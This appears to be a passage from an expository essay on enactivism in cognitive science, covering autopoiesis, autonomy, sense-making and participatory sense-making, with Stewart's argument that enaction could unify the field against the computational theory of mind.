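# Enaction as a paradigm for cognitive science: autonomy, sense-making and the origins of mind

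## The computer model of mind and the origins of the enactive approach

Enaction is the view that cognition is something living beings do as they keep themselves alive. An animal, or even a single cell, regulates how it interacts with its surroundings. As it does so, parts of those surroundings come to matter to it, for example as food or danger. Enactivists say that the creature "brings forth" a world in this way, and they see perception, memory and eventually abstract thought as more elaborate forms of the same activity.

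The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the term in 1991, in *The Embodied Mind*. They were arguing against the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is the rule-governed processing of inner representations, as in a computer. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, still calls that theory the main paradigm in cognitive science, the field in which psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists study the mind together. Most enactive claims deny some part of the theory, so it needs explaining first.

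### Catching a ball

A baseball player hits a high ball towards the far end of the field. It stays in the air for four or five seconds, and an outfielder who was standing somewhere else gets under it and catches it. How does the outfielder do this?

A computational explanation of how an outfielder catches a ball has four stages. The input is light from the ball, which makes a small moving image on the retina. The brain uses the first part of that movement to build an inner model of the ball's estimated position, speed and direction. It then combines this estimate with something like the laws of motion to calculate where and when the ball will land. The output is a set of commands to the legs. The calculation is supposed to run below awareness, like the calculations behind seeing and speaking.

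The inner model in this story consists of representations. A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is how it represents its object as being, for instance as a ball that will land thirty metres behind second base. If the ball lands at twenty metres, the representation was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* gives the standard examples: a belief that Emmanuel Macron is French is true or false, a visual experience of a red sphere is accurate or inaccurate, and a desire for chocolate is fulfilled or thwarted. The possibility of error is essential. A bruise left by a ball carries traces of the ball's size and speed, but it isn't a representation because it can't be wrong about the ball.

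"Calculation" has a fairly exact meaning too. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that looks at one symbol at a time on an endless tape. The machine has finitely many states, and a fixed table determines, based on the current symbol and state, whether it writes, erases or moves along the tape, and which state it enters next. Turing argued that for any step-by-step procedure a person can carry out on symbols, some machine of this kind can carry out the same procedure. Computationalists think that core mental processes are literally computations of this general sort, though they don't think there is a tape in the head, and they allow for limited memory, many processes running at once and an element of chance.

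The computer model of mind was attractive because it explained how a physical device could reason without understanding anything. A computer's steps depend only on the shapes of its symbols, not on what they mean, but logicians had already found rules, stated purely in terms of shape, that lead from true sentences only to true sentences. A device that follows these rules can reason correctly, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this is our best explanation of how a brain does so. Fodor also proposed that the symbols form an inner language. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we would expect if both thoughts were sentences built from the same three inner words. Other computationalists prefer networks of simple connected units, which represent things as patterns of activity across many units. Colombo counts both views as versions of one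 theory.

Whether outfielders in fact calculate landing points is a separate question, and here the everyday example turns awkward. There is a way to catch a ball that involves no prediction. Suppose that the ball is coming straight towards the fielder, and ignore the air. Write *T* for the ball's total time in flight, *v* for its horizontal speed and *g* for the acceleration due to gravity. At time *t* the ball's height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and it still has a horizontal distance of *v*(*T* − *t*) to cover. A fielder who is already standing at the landing point looks up at it at an angle α, and the tangent of that angle is the first quantity divided by the second:

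tan α = *gt* / 2*v*

The term (*T* − *t*) has cancelled, and what remains grows at a constant rate. If a fielder stands too close to the batter, the tangent rises faster and faster as the ball passes overhead. If the fielder stands too far back, the rise slows and then reverses. The fielder can therefore keep the rise steady by backing up when it speeds up and coming in when it slows down. This brings the fielder to the place where the ball arrives without any need to work out where that is.

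Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. In a study that Brown University (2010) announced, twelve experienced ball players (Los Angeles Times, 2010) chased computer-generated fly balls in a virtual environment. Their running fitted this strategy better than the two main rival theories, and the researchers concluded that vision guides the run continuously, "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory".

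That evidence comes from twelve people and one skill, and the question is still open. Brown University's own example was Willie Mays's catch in the 1954 World Series, but Mays turned his back on the ball and ran for the fence, and while he faced the fence he had no angle to keep steady. Researchers at the University of Barcelona have taken up this difficulty. Their model combines what the eye picks up in an initial glance with environmental facts such as gravity, and it accurately predicts how a person will move to make the catch. If people work this way, something in them has to take account of gravity, and a computationalist would call it a representation. The safe conclusion is only that a successful catch does not by itself prove there was an inner model behind it.

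### Functionalism and the mind–body question

If thinking is computation, how do thoughts relate to the brain? Dualists hold that minds are distinct from anything physical. Identity theorists hold that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state, so that pain, for example, is the firing of certain nerve fibres. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of, just as a clock can run on either a pendulum or a quartz crystal.

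The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example of a functionalist account, in which pain is the state that injury usually causes, that makes a creature believe something is wrong with its body and want relief, and that causes wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it. A particular kind of nerve activity may play that role in humans, but some other state might play it in a Martian with a silicon brain, and the Martian would also be in pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. It counts against the identity theory, which seems to imply that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our sensations.

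Functionalism also improved on behaviourism, the older doctrine that mental states are only tendencies to behave. It can account for both an actor who feigns pain and a stoic who hides it, because it defines a mental state partly by its effects on other mental states. For example, believing that it will rain makes someone take an umbrella only if that person also wants to stay dry. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam put functionalism in computational form by identifying mental states with the states in a machine's table.

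Putnam's version ran into trouble fairly soon. In 1972, Ned Block and Fodor pointed out that a machine table has finitely many states, while a person seems able to think indefinitely many different thoughts. Many computationalists therefore dropped the machine table but kept the idea that the mind computes. One can accept functionalism without computationalism, or the reverse. Together they imply that the mind is to the brain roughly what a program is to the machine that runs it, and many cognitive scientists found this a satisfying answer to the mind–body question.

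The computer model implies that being alive is not essential to having a mind, a conclusion enactivists reject. On this model, a living brain happens to run the right program, and something that was never alive might run it too.

### From Chile to Oléron

Their reasons go back to biology. In the early 1970s the Chilean neurobiologist Humberto Maturana and his former student Varela asked what distinguishes living things from everything else. Their answer was autopoiesis, roughly "self-production": a living system such as a cell continually makes its own parts and its own boundary. Maturana had already described living itself as a process of cognition. Autopoiesis is a form of organisation that many different chemical ingredients could in principle have, so Maturana and Varela were not saying that minds need a special material. The disagreement with functionalism is about which organisation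 a mind needs, and whether a system that does not have to produce and maintain itself could have it.

Varela, Thompson and Rosch began work on *The Embodied Mind* in the mid-1980s, when the computational approach was dominant but in some difficulty. Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017) tell this history from the enactive side in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the varieties of enactivism, and admit that their version is partial. By their account, computational models did badly at things people find easy, such as moving about and recognising what they see, and philosophers could not agree on what a representation was. Alternatives were also multiplying. The psychologist James Gibson had argued that animals perceive opportunities for action directly, without needing to reconstruct the scene internally. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was building machines with no central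 model of their surroundings. One of them, Herbert, wandered around the laboratories of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting empty drink cans, using a set of simple behaviours that could each suppress the others.

Some of this has dated, because computers have since become very good at recognising images. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the computational theory puts the breakthrough in 2012. Colombo counts the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language among the main supports for the computational theory. But the successful programs were neural networks, and Ward and colleagues list early networks among the trends that seemed at odds with the dominant view around 1990. The success of these programs is strong evidence against the claim that no computer could do such things, but much weaker evidence for Fodor's view that we think in inner sentences.

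*The Embodied Mind* added two things that the robots and the networks lacked, Maturana and Varela's biology and an interest in lived experience, meaning experience as it is for the person who has it. The book aimed to close the gap between the scientific picture of the mind and the way life feels from the inside, drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had studied the body's part in perception, and on Buddhist traditions of meditation. Its initial definition of the enactive approach has two parts. Perception consists in perceptually guided action, and cognitive structures arise from the recurring patterns of sensing and moving that make such guidance possible. The outfielder who runs so as to keep an angle climbing steadily illustrates the first part, since each step changes what the fielder sees, which in turn determines the next step.

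Fifteen years later the approach had enough adherents to fill a summer school. The Association pour la Recherche Cognitive, a French cognitive science society, held it on the Île d'Oléron, off the Atlantic coast of France, from 29 May to 3 June 2006, under the auspices of the national research organisation CNRS. The school led to a book, and the Rider University library record lists John Stewart, Olivier Gapenne and Ezequiel Di Paolo as its editors. It came out in 2010 as *Enaction: Toward a New Paradigm for Cognitive Science*. According to the publisher's description of the 2014 paperback, the book aims for a framework that reaches "from the cell to society" and opposes the computational theory of mind. Its chapters cover robotics, child development, neuroscience and language. Stewart wrote the first, which runs from the origin of life to consciousness and writing.

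Stewart, an Englishman from Hitchin, came to the subject from genetics, in which he took a doctorate in 1966 after studying at Cambridge. From 1979 he worked for the CNRS in France. The University of Southern Denmark's short biographical page, *John Stewart*, lists his fields as the sociology of science, theoretical immunology, cognitive science and the philosophy of technology. It also mentions books by him on the dispute over IQ and heredity, genetic engineering and the evolution of the immune system. He spent the later part of his career at the University of Technology of Compiègne, north of Paris, where a group of researchers held that tools and social life help to make human cognition what it is.

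Stewart's training as a geneticist shows in what he chose to attack. *John Stewart* (Lenay, 2022), written by a member of the Compiègne group, describes his two long campaigns, one against reducing living things to genetic information and the other against computational accounts of the mind. Stewart saw them as one campaign, with the slogan "Life = cognition". In both, he objected to the idea that a code, in the genes or in the head, explains what an organism does. In *Breathing Life into Biology*, he complains that a biology of genes and molecules leaves out the organisms.

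Steiner (2021) records in *Life, Knowledge and Values* that Stewart died that year. In October 2021 the journal *Adaptive Behavior* devoted much of an issue to his work. The contents list on dblp, an online bibliography, includes an essay by Di Paolo on Stewart's "adventure of ideas" and one by Inman Harvey, an artificial life researcher, on life and cognition. The journal also reprinted Tom Froese's epilogue to *Questioning Life and Cognition*, a 2012 book manuscript by Stewart. Froese (2021), a cognitive scientist whom Stewart had encouraged as a student, credits him with making the enactive research community feel like a family. Because contributors to memorial issues are usually friends, criticism of Stewart's views has to come from other sources.

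### Three varieties

The word "enactivism" now covers several positions that agree on less than the shared name suggests.

- Autopoietic enactivists, the line of Varela, Thompson, Di Paolo and Stewart, ground cognition in the way living things produce and maintain themselves.
- Sensorimotor enactivists, notably the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë, explain perception through the perceiver's practical mastery of how sensations change with movement.
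- Radical enactivists, led by the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, hold that basic minds have no content at all.

The autopoietic variety is the main subject of what follows, and the other two come in where they support or challenge it. Hutto and Myin, for instance, want to remove talk of content from Varela and Thompson's writings as well as from the computationalists', as the review of *Evolving Enactivism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* shows. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) counts a fourth variety, which concerns the understanding that arises between people as they interact, but its proponents largely build on the first.

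According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, several of the people labelled "autopoietic" dislike the term because they have added much to what Maturana and Varela proposed. They now think self-production is at most necessary for the kinds of cognition that involve dealing with a world, and they use a broader notion, autonomy, to explain what else is required.

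## Autonomy, sense-making and embodiment

Enactivists explain the mind with a few concepts, each building on the ones before it. The first is autopoiesis, which is easiest to see in a single cell.

A cell's membrane is a thin, oily film that lets some molecules pass and holds others in. The reactions of metabolism take place inside it, releasing energy and making new materials. Many of these reactions depend on catalysts, molecules that speed up a reaction without being consumed by it. Without a membrane, the catalysts would drift away and the reactions would slow down or stop. Metabolism in turn supplies the materials that repair the membrane, which is always deteriorating.

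A cell mostly produces its own components, whereas a bakery produces bread and gets its ovens from other firms. The cell's molecules are replaced over time, but the pattern in which they produce one another stays the same. Enactivists call this pattern the cell's organisation, and the particular molecules present at any moment its structure. A cell that died a second ago still has nearly the same molecules in nearly the same places, but they no longer produce one another, so its organisation is gone. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer complain that writers who try to merge enaction with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how organisms persist, tend to overlook this distinction.

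### Operational closure

Only systems that produce their own parts are autopoietic in this sense. Nerve cells do not produce one another by firing, but Varela thought that the nervous and immune systems had some of the cell's circular organisation, and in 1979 he generalised the idea to cover them. The general notion is operational closure, in which every process in a network depends on another process in the network and supports one in turn.

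In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson describe how a scientist could test for operational closure. The scientist interferes with one process and watches whether others stop or merely change. Unplugging an air conditioner stops temperature control, for example, while turning the thermostat's dial only changes the temperature at which the room settles. The scientist draws an arrow from the first process to another only if the other stops, since a mere change doesn't show that the first enables it. After enough of these tests, the scientist looks for a group of processes in which every member has at least one arrow from another member and at least one to another member.

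This example reduces the chemistry of a bacterium living in a glass of milk to four processes. The table adds two processes outside the cell.

| Process | What it needs | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism: breaking down sugar for energy and materials | Enzyme production, containment, the supply of sugar | Enzyme production, membrane repair, the souring of the milk |
| Enzyme production: making the cell's catalysts | Metabolism, containment | Metabolism, membrane repair |
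| Membrane repair | Metabolism, enzyme production | Containment |
| Containment: holding the cell's molecules together | Membrane repair | Metabolism, enzyme production |
| Supply of milk sugar | Nothing in the cell | Metabolism |
| Souring of the milk | Metabolism | Nothing in the cell |

The first four processes form an operationally closed network. If enzyme production stops, metabolism continues until the old enzymes wear out, then fails, followed by membrane repair and containment. The bacterium would also starve without sugar, but the sugar supply is outside the network because no arrow leads back to it, since the sugar would be in the milk even if the bacterium had never existed. Di Paolo and Thompson make the same point about plants, which need sunlight but do nothing to sustain the sun. The souring of the milk is outside too, because it depends on the network but no process in the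 network depends on it. Warming the glass slightly speeds up the reactions but does not start or stop any of them, so it gets no arrow.

"Closed" therefore doesn't mean sealed off. The bacterium trades with the milk all the time, and has to.

The test also bears on what counts as one system. Where a robot ends is largely a matter of convenience, since an engineer may or may not count the charging station as part of it. Di Paolo and Thompson think functionalists pick out every cognitive system by convention in this way. A scientist studying the bacterium also makes choices, and one who ignored the membrane would probably miss the loop. But the loop exists whether or not the scientist looks for it, and describing metabolism as hundreds of separate reactions would not make it go away. Enactivists call the cell "self-individuating" because its own activity marks it off from the milk.

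### Precariousness and autonomy

Operational closure is too easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson's example is a cellular automaton, a computer grid in which each square's next state depends on the states of its neighbours. Once the grid has settled down, each square stays the same because its neighbours do. This is a closed network of dependence, but nothing in it tends to run down, and no work is needed to maintain it.

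Enactivists therefore add a second condition, precariousness. A process in a closed network is precarious if it would stop or run down without the network. Closure does not guarantee this, because a process that depends on others in the network may also have support from outside it. If the process would carry on with the outside support alone, it is not precarious. A biochemist can keep some of a cell's reactions going in a test tube, but that does not count against their precariousness, because the biochemist has supplied new conditions. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson asks what happens without the network in otherwise equivalent physical circumstances. When a cell is broken open in such circumstances, its contents disperse into the surrounding fluid.

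Autonomy, in the enactive sense, is operational closure under precarious conditions. An autonomous system maintains itself through its own activity, and it can never stop, because each of its parts would decay without the activity of the others. Di Paolo and Thompson speak of the system having to "buy time". The philosopher Hans Jonas, on whom enactivists often draw, had called this condition "needful freedom". A living thing is free of any particular bit of matter, since it constantly replaces its molecules, but it isn't free to stop replacing them. Engineers use the word "autonomy" differently. A driverless car steers itself, but its steering doesn't keep its engine and wheels from falling apart, so it is not autonomous in the enactive sense.

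Enactivists also describe autonomy as emergent, because the bacterium's network maintains itself although no single molecule in it does. The network in turn affects its molecules, since the membrane it maintains determines which reactions can take place inside.

Di Paolo and Thompson think functionalism cannot account for autonomy because autonomous systems are precarious. Functionalists define a state by what it contributes, but precariousness is the tendency of every contributing part to break down, and it contributes nothing itself. A programmer can simulate a cell and include a number that counts down as the membrane decays, but the computer's hardware and power supply keep that number stored whether or not the simulated cell repairs anything. Di Paolo and Thompson conclude that a computer model of an autonomous system is not an autonomous system, just as a model of a river isn't a river.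 They leave open whether someone could build an autonomous system from suitable materials.

The argument seems right about simulated cells. It counts against functionalism as a theory of mind only if a mind has to belong to something that maintains itself, which functionalists deny. Precariousness is still being developed as a concept. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide it into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They work out how the three are related using the glider, a pattern of five squares that moves across the grid of a cellular automaton called the Game of Life.

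### Why survival is not enough

The account so far leaves out meaning. In 2002 Varela and Andreas Weber tried to derive it directly from autopoiesis. They reasoned that because a living thing has to keep producing itself, some events are good for it and others bad, and it therefore has a point of view on the world.

Di Paolo argued in 2005 that this was too quick. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a system either produces itself or doesn't. For example, two cells in a drying pond might respond differently as the water grows saltier. The first is only robust, meaning that it tolerates salt up to a limit and then dies. The second registers the rise and begins pumping salt out. While both are alive, both are producing themselves. A chemist could say that the first cell is in trouble, and Di Paolo would agree that the salt is bad for it, but nothing in that cell's own activity distinguishes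 dangerous conditions from safe ones.

The second cell has what Di Paolo calls adaptivity. It monitors its own state, detects at least some of the changes pushing it towards the limits of survival, and acts against them. With adaptivity, conditions can be better or worse for the cell by degrees while it is still alive, rather than only survivable or fatal.

Thompson describes artificial vesicles, tiny bubbles made by chemists that come close to the first cell. They are minimally autopoietic because they produce more of their own boundary and mend it when it ruptures. But they have no internal metabolism and cannot adjust how they interact with their surroundings. Thompson therefore concludes that autopoiesis alone is not enough for life, let alone for a point of view, whereas Maturana and Varela originally held that it was enough for life.

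Enactivists define sense-making, their central concept, as an autonomous, adaptive system's regulation of its interactions according to what they mean for its continued existence. Di Paolo and Thompson call this cognition in its most general form. Writing alone, Thompson uses the word more carefully, saying that a single-celled organism makes sense of its surroundings but is not cognitive if being cognitive means having one's mind directed at objects. Enactivists disagree about whether life and cognition are the same thing, as do researchers outside enactivism.

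This definition also gives an account of what is good or bad for a creature. For Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, a situation has value in so far as it makes a self-sustaining, precarious process more or less able to continue. They contrast this with the common view that evolution has built values into animals, as a sort of table in the genes or the brain that marks food as good and poison as bad. They imagine a mutation that marks poison as good. The poison would still kill the mutant, as it would have killed its parents, so food must be good because of the kind of system the animal is. They also describe a patient who takes rising doses of a drug until the body cannot do without it. A dose that would kill most people now keeps this patient alive, although the patient's genes have not changed.

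The argument shows that a signal in the brain cannot make poison good. It doesn't rule out the more modest view that the signal is the animal's estimate of what is good, and that the mutation has made this estimate wrong. But an inner estimate that can be wrong is a representation in the computationalist sense, so an enactivist can't simply accept this view.

### The bacterium and the sugar

Thompson describes the standard example of sense-making, a bacterium swimming towards food. Many bacteria are rod-shaped and swim by rotating whip-like filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn in a coordinated way, they bundle into a propeller and the cell goes straight; otherwise it tumbles at random. These bacteria can detect around fifty chemicals. Sugars and amino acids attract them, while acids and heavy metals repel them.

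As it moves, the cell registers whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling over time, so it does not need a map of where the sugar is. It keeps going while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, the cell tumbles until it happens to point in a direction where the concentration rises again, then sets off that way. This lets it travel long distances to better places. The outfielder who keeps an angle rising steadily does something similar.

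Sugar is food because a cell has to keep itself going, can use sugar to do so, and steers by it. Chemical structure alone doesn't make sugar food, since sucrose has the same structure in a sealed jar, where it feeds nothing. Thompson adds that it isn't enough to say how the sugar binds to molecules in the cell's membrane, since binding is only chemistry too. Without such creatures, the molecule would still exist but would no longer be food.

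"Bringing forth a world" means roughly that meaning comes about between an organism and its environment, rather than existing ready-made in either. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore reject the view, found in Gibson's psychology, that animals pick up meaning already present in their surroundings. The phrase doesn't imply that bacteria create molecules, or that the physical world is shapeless until some organism gives it form. Thompson is explicit that sugar can matter to a bacterium only because sugar forms gradients and can cross a membrane, and bacteria control neither of those facts.

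Enactivists have not always been clear about the organism's part in bringing forth its world. Thompson recalls that when he and Varela were writing *The Embodied Mind* in the late 1980s, Varela kept writing that the organism enacts its world. Thompson worried that this sounded as if the organism invented the world, so he would rewrite the sentence to say that the interaction of organism and environment brings the world forth. Varela was happy with the changes, but Thompson later admitted that they did not settle the question. If the bacterium shapes what counts as its environment, the sugar also pulls the bacterium along, and it is fair to ask how the relation differs from two magnets attracting each other. Thompson answers that each influences the other, but only the organism controls the interaction. Much as a bird uses the wind to glide, the bacterium can change the terms of the exchange,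 for instance by swimming away, which the sugar usually can't do.

Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that metabolism, the process by which the cell makes itself, guides a bacterium's swimming. For decades researchers had assumed that it did not, and that a bacterium would follow a gradient whether it was starving or full. In some species, however, the cell is not attracted to chemicals that resemble food but that it cannot metabolise, although they excite the same sensors. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant ends the cell's attraction to that chemical only. If another chemical that the cell can metabolise is present, the cell stops swimming towards any of the attractants studied. Matthew Egbert and colleagues built a computer model in which a simplified metabolism modulates the swimming. The simulated bacteria swam towards resources and away from substances that interfered with metabolism,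 and they ignored gradients when resources were plentiful.

These results fit the enactive account well, but they cover only some species. When a bacterium follows a chemical regardless of the state of its metabolism, the link between the sugar and the cell's survival depends on evolutionary history, and enactivists had hoped to improve on that kind of explanation. Di Paolo and colleagues imagine a bacterium swimming up a gradient of saccharin as if it were sugar. They treat this mistake as a small achievement, since only a creature for which things have significance can be deceived. In species where metabolism guides swimming directly, saccharin should not deceive the cell.

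### A candle flame and a thermostat

Each condition in the definition of sense-making rules something out, and two familiar objects show which.

A candle flame melts wax, the wick draws the liquid wax up, the flame's heat vaporises it, and the vapour burns and gives off more heat. Each step in this cycle depends on another, and if one stops, they all do. A flame is therefore self-maintaining, and Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution*, treat it as a much less resilient relative of living systems. It isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't make a membrane, wax or a wick. But it is hard to see which part of Di Paolo and Thompson's definition of autonomy would exclude it, and that is a slight problem for a concept that is supposed to identify bodies.

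The flame is not adaptive. In a draught it flickers and may recover, but it does not detect that it is close to going out and act to prevent it. When the wax runs low, the flame shrinks only because less fuel reaches it. Thompson reaches the same conclusion about soap bubbles and waves, which hold their form without regulating their exchanges by any norm. For Heylighen and colleagues, systems get from flames to cells by acquiring ways to resist disturbance, such as negative feedback, reserves, and alternative routes to the same product. On that view, the difference looks more like one of degree than enactivists usually suggest.

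Unlike the flame, a thermostat regulates. It detects that the room has drifted from its set temperature and switches on the heating to bring it back. But it lacks operational closure and precariousness, because its metal and wiring don't depend on the room staying at twenty degrees and would be undamaged if the heating broke down. Somebody chose twenty degrees, and the thermostat would regulate just as well at a temperature that made the house unliveable. It has nothing at stake in the regulation, and enactivists want a system that both regulates and has something at stake in doing so.

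### The body as an autonomous system

Many cognitive scientists now agree that the body matters to thinking, but they mean different things by this. In *Embodiment and sense-making in autism*, De Jaegher (2013) distinguishes the main views. Some functionalists hold that the body simplifies the brain's work, as when people count on their fingers, while sensorimotor enactivists tie perception to skilled movement. Autopoietic enactivists accept that the body plays roles like these and add that it is precarious and has needs. De Jaegher argues that a creature without needs would have no reason to care about its world.

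This is why enactivists reject definitions of embodiment that require only a physical body. Di Paolo and colleagues remark that a word processor running on a computer would be embodied by that standard. They also reject the picture of the body as "a puppet controlled by the brain". If a body is an autonomous system, the brain and the rest of the body sustain each other.

The body contains several overlapping autonomous systems, three of which Varela studied. Metabolism maintains the identity of the cell, and the immune system maintains that of the multicellular organism. The nervous system maintains the identity of a perceiving and acting animal, through patterns of activity that help to produce further activity. Patterns of sensing and moving can also sustain themselves. A smoker's craving leads to a cigarette, which sustains the craving, and if the smoker stops, the craving weakens in time.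 Such a habit is a closed and precarious loop of actions and urges, and it need not serve survival. Di Paolo and colleagues use smoking to argue against Weber, who seemed to derive every value from metabolism. They say that addiction may have a metabolic explanation, but that it does not follow that smoking is about survival in the way that breathing is.

The boundaries of these systems don't have to match the skin. Di Paolo and Thompson allow that a neural implant could become part of the nervous system's closed network if it and the network's processes came to depend on each other.

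Di Paolo and colleagues used two simulated robots to show what it could mean for value to belong to a whole system. The first had two wheels, two light sensors that were either on or off, and a small neural network. Simulated evolution shaped the network so that the robot approached lights and produced a signal that rose as it got closer. The signal worked well, even though the part of the network that produced it only responded positively to the left sensor and negatively to the right one. This worked because the robot approached the light from one side, with the left sensor on throughout and the right one turning on for shorter and shorter periods.

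The researchers then used the signal to train the robot, letting the connections between its sensors and wheels change in whatever way made the signal highest. Performance collapsed. The robot ended up circling the light at a distance, which kept the left sensor on and the right one off. As its movements changed, the signal no longer indicated that the robot was getting closer to the light.

In the second robot, each unit of the network adjusted its own connections to keep its activity within a target range. Selection had favoured networks that both did this and found lights. When the researchers swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first moved away from the light. It gradually began approaching it again, although none of its ancestors had experienced swapped sensors.

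The first result is a good reason not to treat a brain region as the location of value just because its activity rises when things go well. It is not a general refutation, because Di Paolo and colleagues concede that a fixed signal can teach successfully in robots with a narrow range of behaviour. They ask their opponents to explain how a living brain could keep such a signal fixed. The second robot only illustrates sense-making at the neural level. The researchers chose the target range and rewarded finding lights, and by their own account of autonomy, no simulation is at risk of running down.

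Di Paolo and colleagues cannot say what ties the levels together into one self. Varela called the organism "a meshwork of selfless selves", which they think avoids the question. The levels can conflict, as in an autoimmune disease, where the immune system attacks the body it belongs to. Di Paolo and colleagues also leave open whether genuine values could exist without autopoiesis at some underlying level.

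### Making sense together

The loops described so far each belong to one body, but De Jaegher and Di Paolo proposed in 2007 that the same kind of loop can form between people.

Two people meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but they step to the same side, then both correct and are face to face again. Each step responds to the other's last step and prompts the next, so the pattern keeps itself going for a few seconds even though neither person wants it to. De Jaegher gives another example, a phone call that neither caller can end although both feel the conversation is over.

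In the corridor example, the coordination comes from the encounter itself, but coordination can have other sources. Di Paolo and colleagues describe two pedestrians who turn their heads at the same moment because someone has screamed behind them, so the coordination comes from outside. If both turned their heads because an odd neurological condition made them do so every hour on the hour, it would come from something already in each of them.

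Fantasia, De Jaegher and Fasulo (2014), in *We can work it out*, restate the definition of social interaction, which has two conditions. The participants' coordination and mutual adjustments must sustain each other, so that the interaction becomes a self-maintaining process. The participants must also remain autonomous, although the interaction may widen or narrow what they can do, since a person who lost all autonomy would be no more than an object or a tool for the other.

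The idea of participatory sense-making starts from the claim that people make sense of things by moving and acting. Because they can coordinate their movements and actions, the argument goes, they can take part in one another's sense-making, and the result may not be the work of any one person. Di Paolo and Thompson describe cases ranging from one person drawing another's attention to something overlooked to two people creating a piece of work that neither could have created separately. Fantasia and colleagues point out that when an adult picks up a baby, the baby adjusts its posture in advance, and relaxes if the adult doesn't complete the lift. The adult and baby are doing the lifting together, though the adult supplies nearly all the force.

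De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue against the idea that other people's minds are hidden and that we have to work out what is in them. In one standard theory, we infer thoughts and intentions from behaviour. In another, we simulate the other person, using our own mind as the model. Both theories locate understanding inside one person's head, with the interaction providing only evidence. Enactivists reply that intentions often form during the interaction. For example, passengers on a crowded bus can shuffle to make room for a newcomer without anyone planning it first.

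The corridor and the bus show that an encounter can change what people do and even what they intend, but it is less clear that the encounter is autonomous in the sense that a cell is. A cell dies when its processes end, but nobody is worse off when the sidestepping ends. Di Paolo and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they ask, of any self-sustaining process apart from a living thing, for whom its values would be values. In the corridor, the natural answer is the two people, who both want to get past. Experiments with pairs of people give a better idea of how much the interaction contributes beyond what each person brings.

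## Stewart's argument that enaction can unify cognitive science

Autonomy and sense-making began as ideas about living things, and a cognitive scientist who studies grammar or memory could accept them without changing their work. Stewart goes further in "Foundational Issues in Enaction as a Paradigm for Cognitive Science", the opening chapter of the 2010 book, arguing that enaction could serve as the framework for the whole field. He and his fellow editors had decided to develop an alternative to the computational theory rather than repeat the familiar criticisms of it.

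### What a paradigm has to do

Stewart argues that a paradigm for cognitive science must give a genuine answer to the mind–body problem and a common core to the separate disciplines, at the very least psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. (Whether enaction is a paradigm in the historian Thomas Kuhn's stricter sense is a separate dispute.) He grants that the computational theory meets both requirements, so pointing out its mistakes won't be enough unless an alternative such as enaction can meet them too.

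The computational theory answers the mind–body problem with functionalism, which treats thoughts as real without adding anything non-physical to the brain. Lenay (2021), in *Perceiving at a distance*, describes Stewart as wanting much the same thing, a natural science of the mind that does not eliminate the mind.

An example shows the common core. Someone hears the sentence "The dog that chased the cats was brown." A linguist states the rule by which "was" agrees with "dog" rather than the nearer "cats". A psychologist measures whether people slow down when a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. A neuroscientist looks for brain activity that accompanies the slowing. If the mind computes, all three study the same process. The linguist describes what the listener's brain computes, the psychologist describes the steps it takes, and the neuroscientist describes the cells that carry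 them out.

Stewart's own answer to the mind–body problem starts from a living body instead of a machine. If life is cognition, as his slogan says, we don't need to add a mind to the body or find the program it runs, because cognition is something a body does in staying alive. This answer works better for regulation than for experience, because it leaves open why sugar should taste of anything, though functionalists face that question too.

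Enactivists propose replacing computation with the loop of sensing and acting as the common core of cognitive science. Two people talking about the brown dog affect each other: a sentence changes where the listener looks, and the listener's glance or frown changes what the speaker says next. A neuroscientist can study how brain activity shapes this exchange, a psychologist how children learn to take part in it, and a linguist how a community's ways of speaking influence it. Enactivists have yet to achieve this unification, and their account of the linguist's part is vaguer than the computational one, which included an exact rule.

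The 2010 book was partly an attempt to keep the promise, although a few contributors still write of spatial coding or conscious simulation, terms that seem to come from the theory the book opposes. These contributors may not mean the terms representationally, but a reader can't always tell.

### The sensorimotor loop

Many explanations in psychology are linear. The senses deliver information, the mind processes it, and the muscles carry out the result. Critics call this the "sandwich" model, with cognition as the filling. *Picturing Organisms and Their Environments* traces similar complaints back to the end of the nineteenth century and notes that linear explanations are still common in cognitive psychology and neuroscience.

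In the sensorimotor loop, sensation guides action, and action in turn changes what is sensed. Someone who rests a still fingertip on cloth feels some pressure but little of the weave. If the finger moves sideways, the threads catch on it and the cloth feels rough. The roughness prompts a slower, lighter stroke, which brings out finer detail, and the detail prompts another stroke.

In symbols, let *s* be what an organism senses at some moment, *a* what it then does, *e* the state of its surroundings and *s*′ what it senses next. The loop has two halves:

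*a* = *G*(*s*)

*s*′ = *H*(*a*, *e*)

*G* stands for how the organism's body and nervous system turn sensing into action, and *H* for how an action in those surroundings produces the next sensation, *s*′. This then replaces *s*, and the cycle starts again. The action may also change *e*, as when an animal eats the food it has found.

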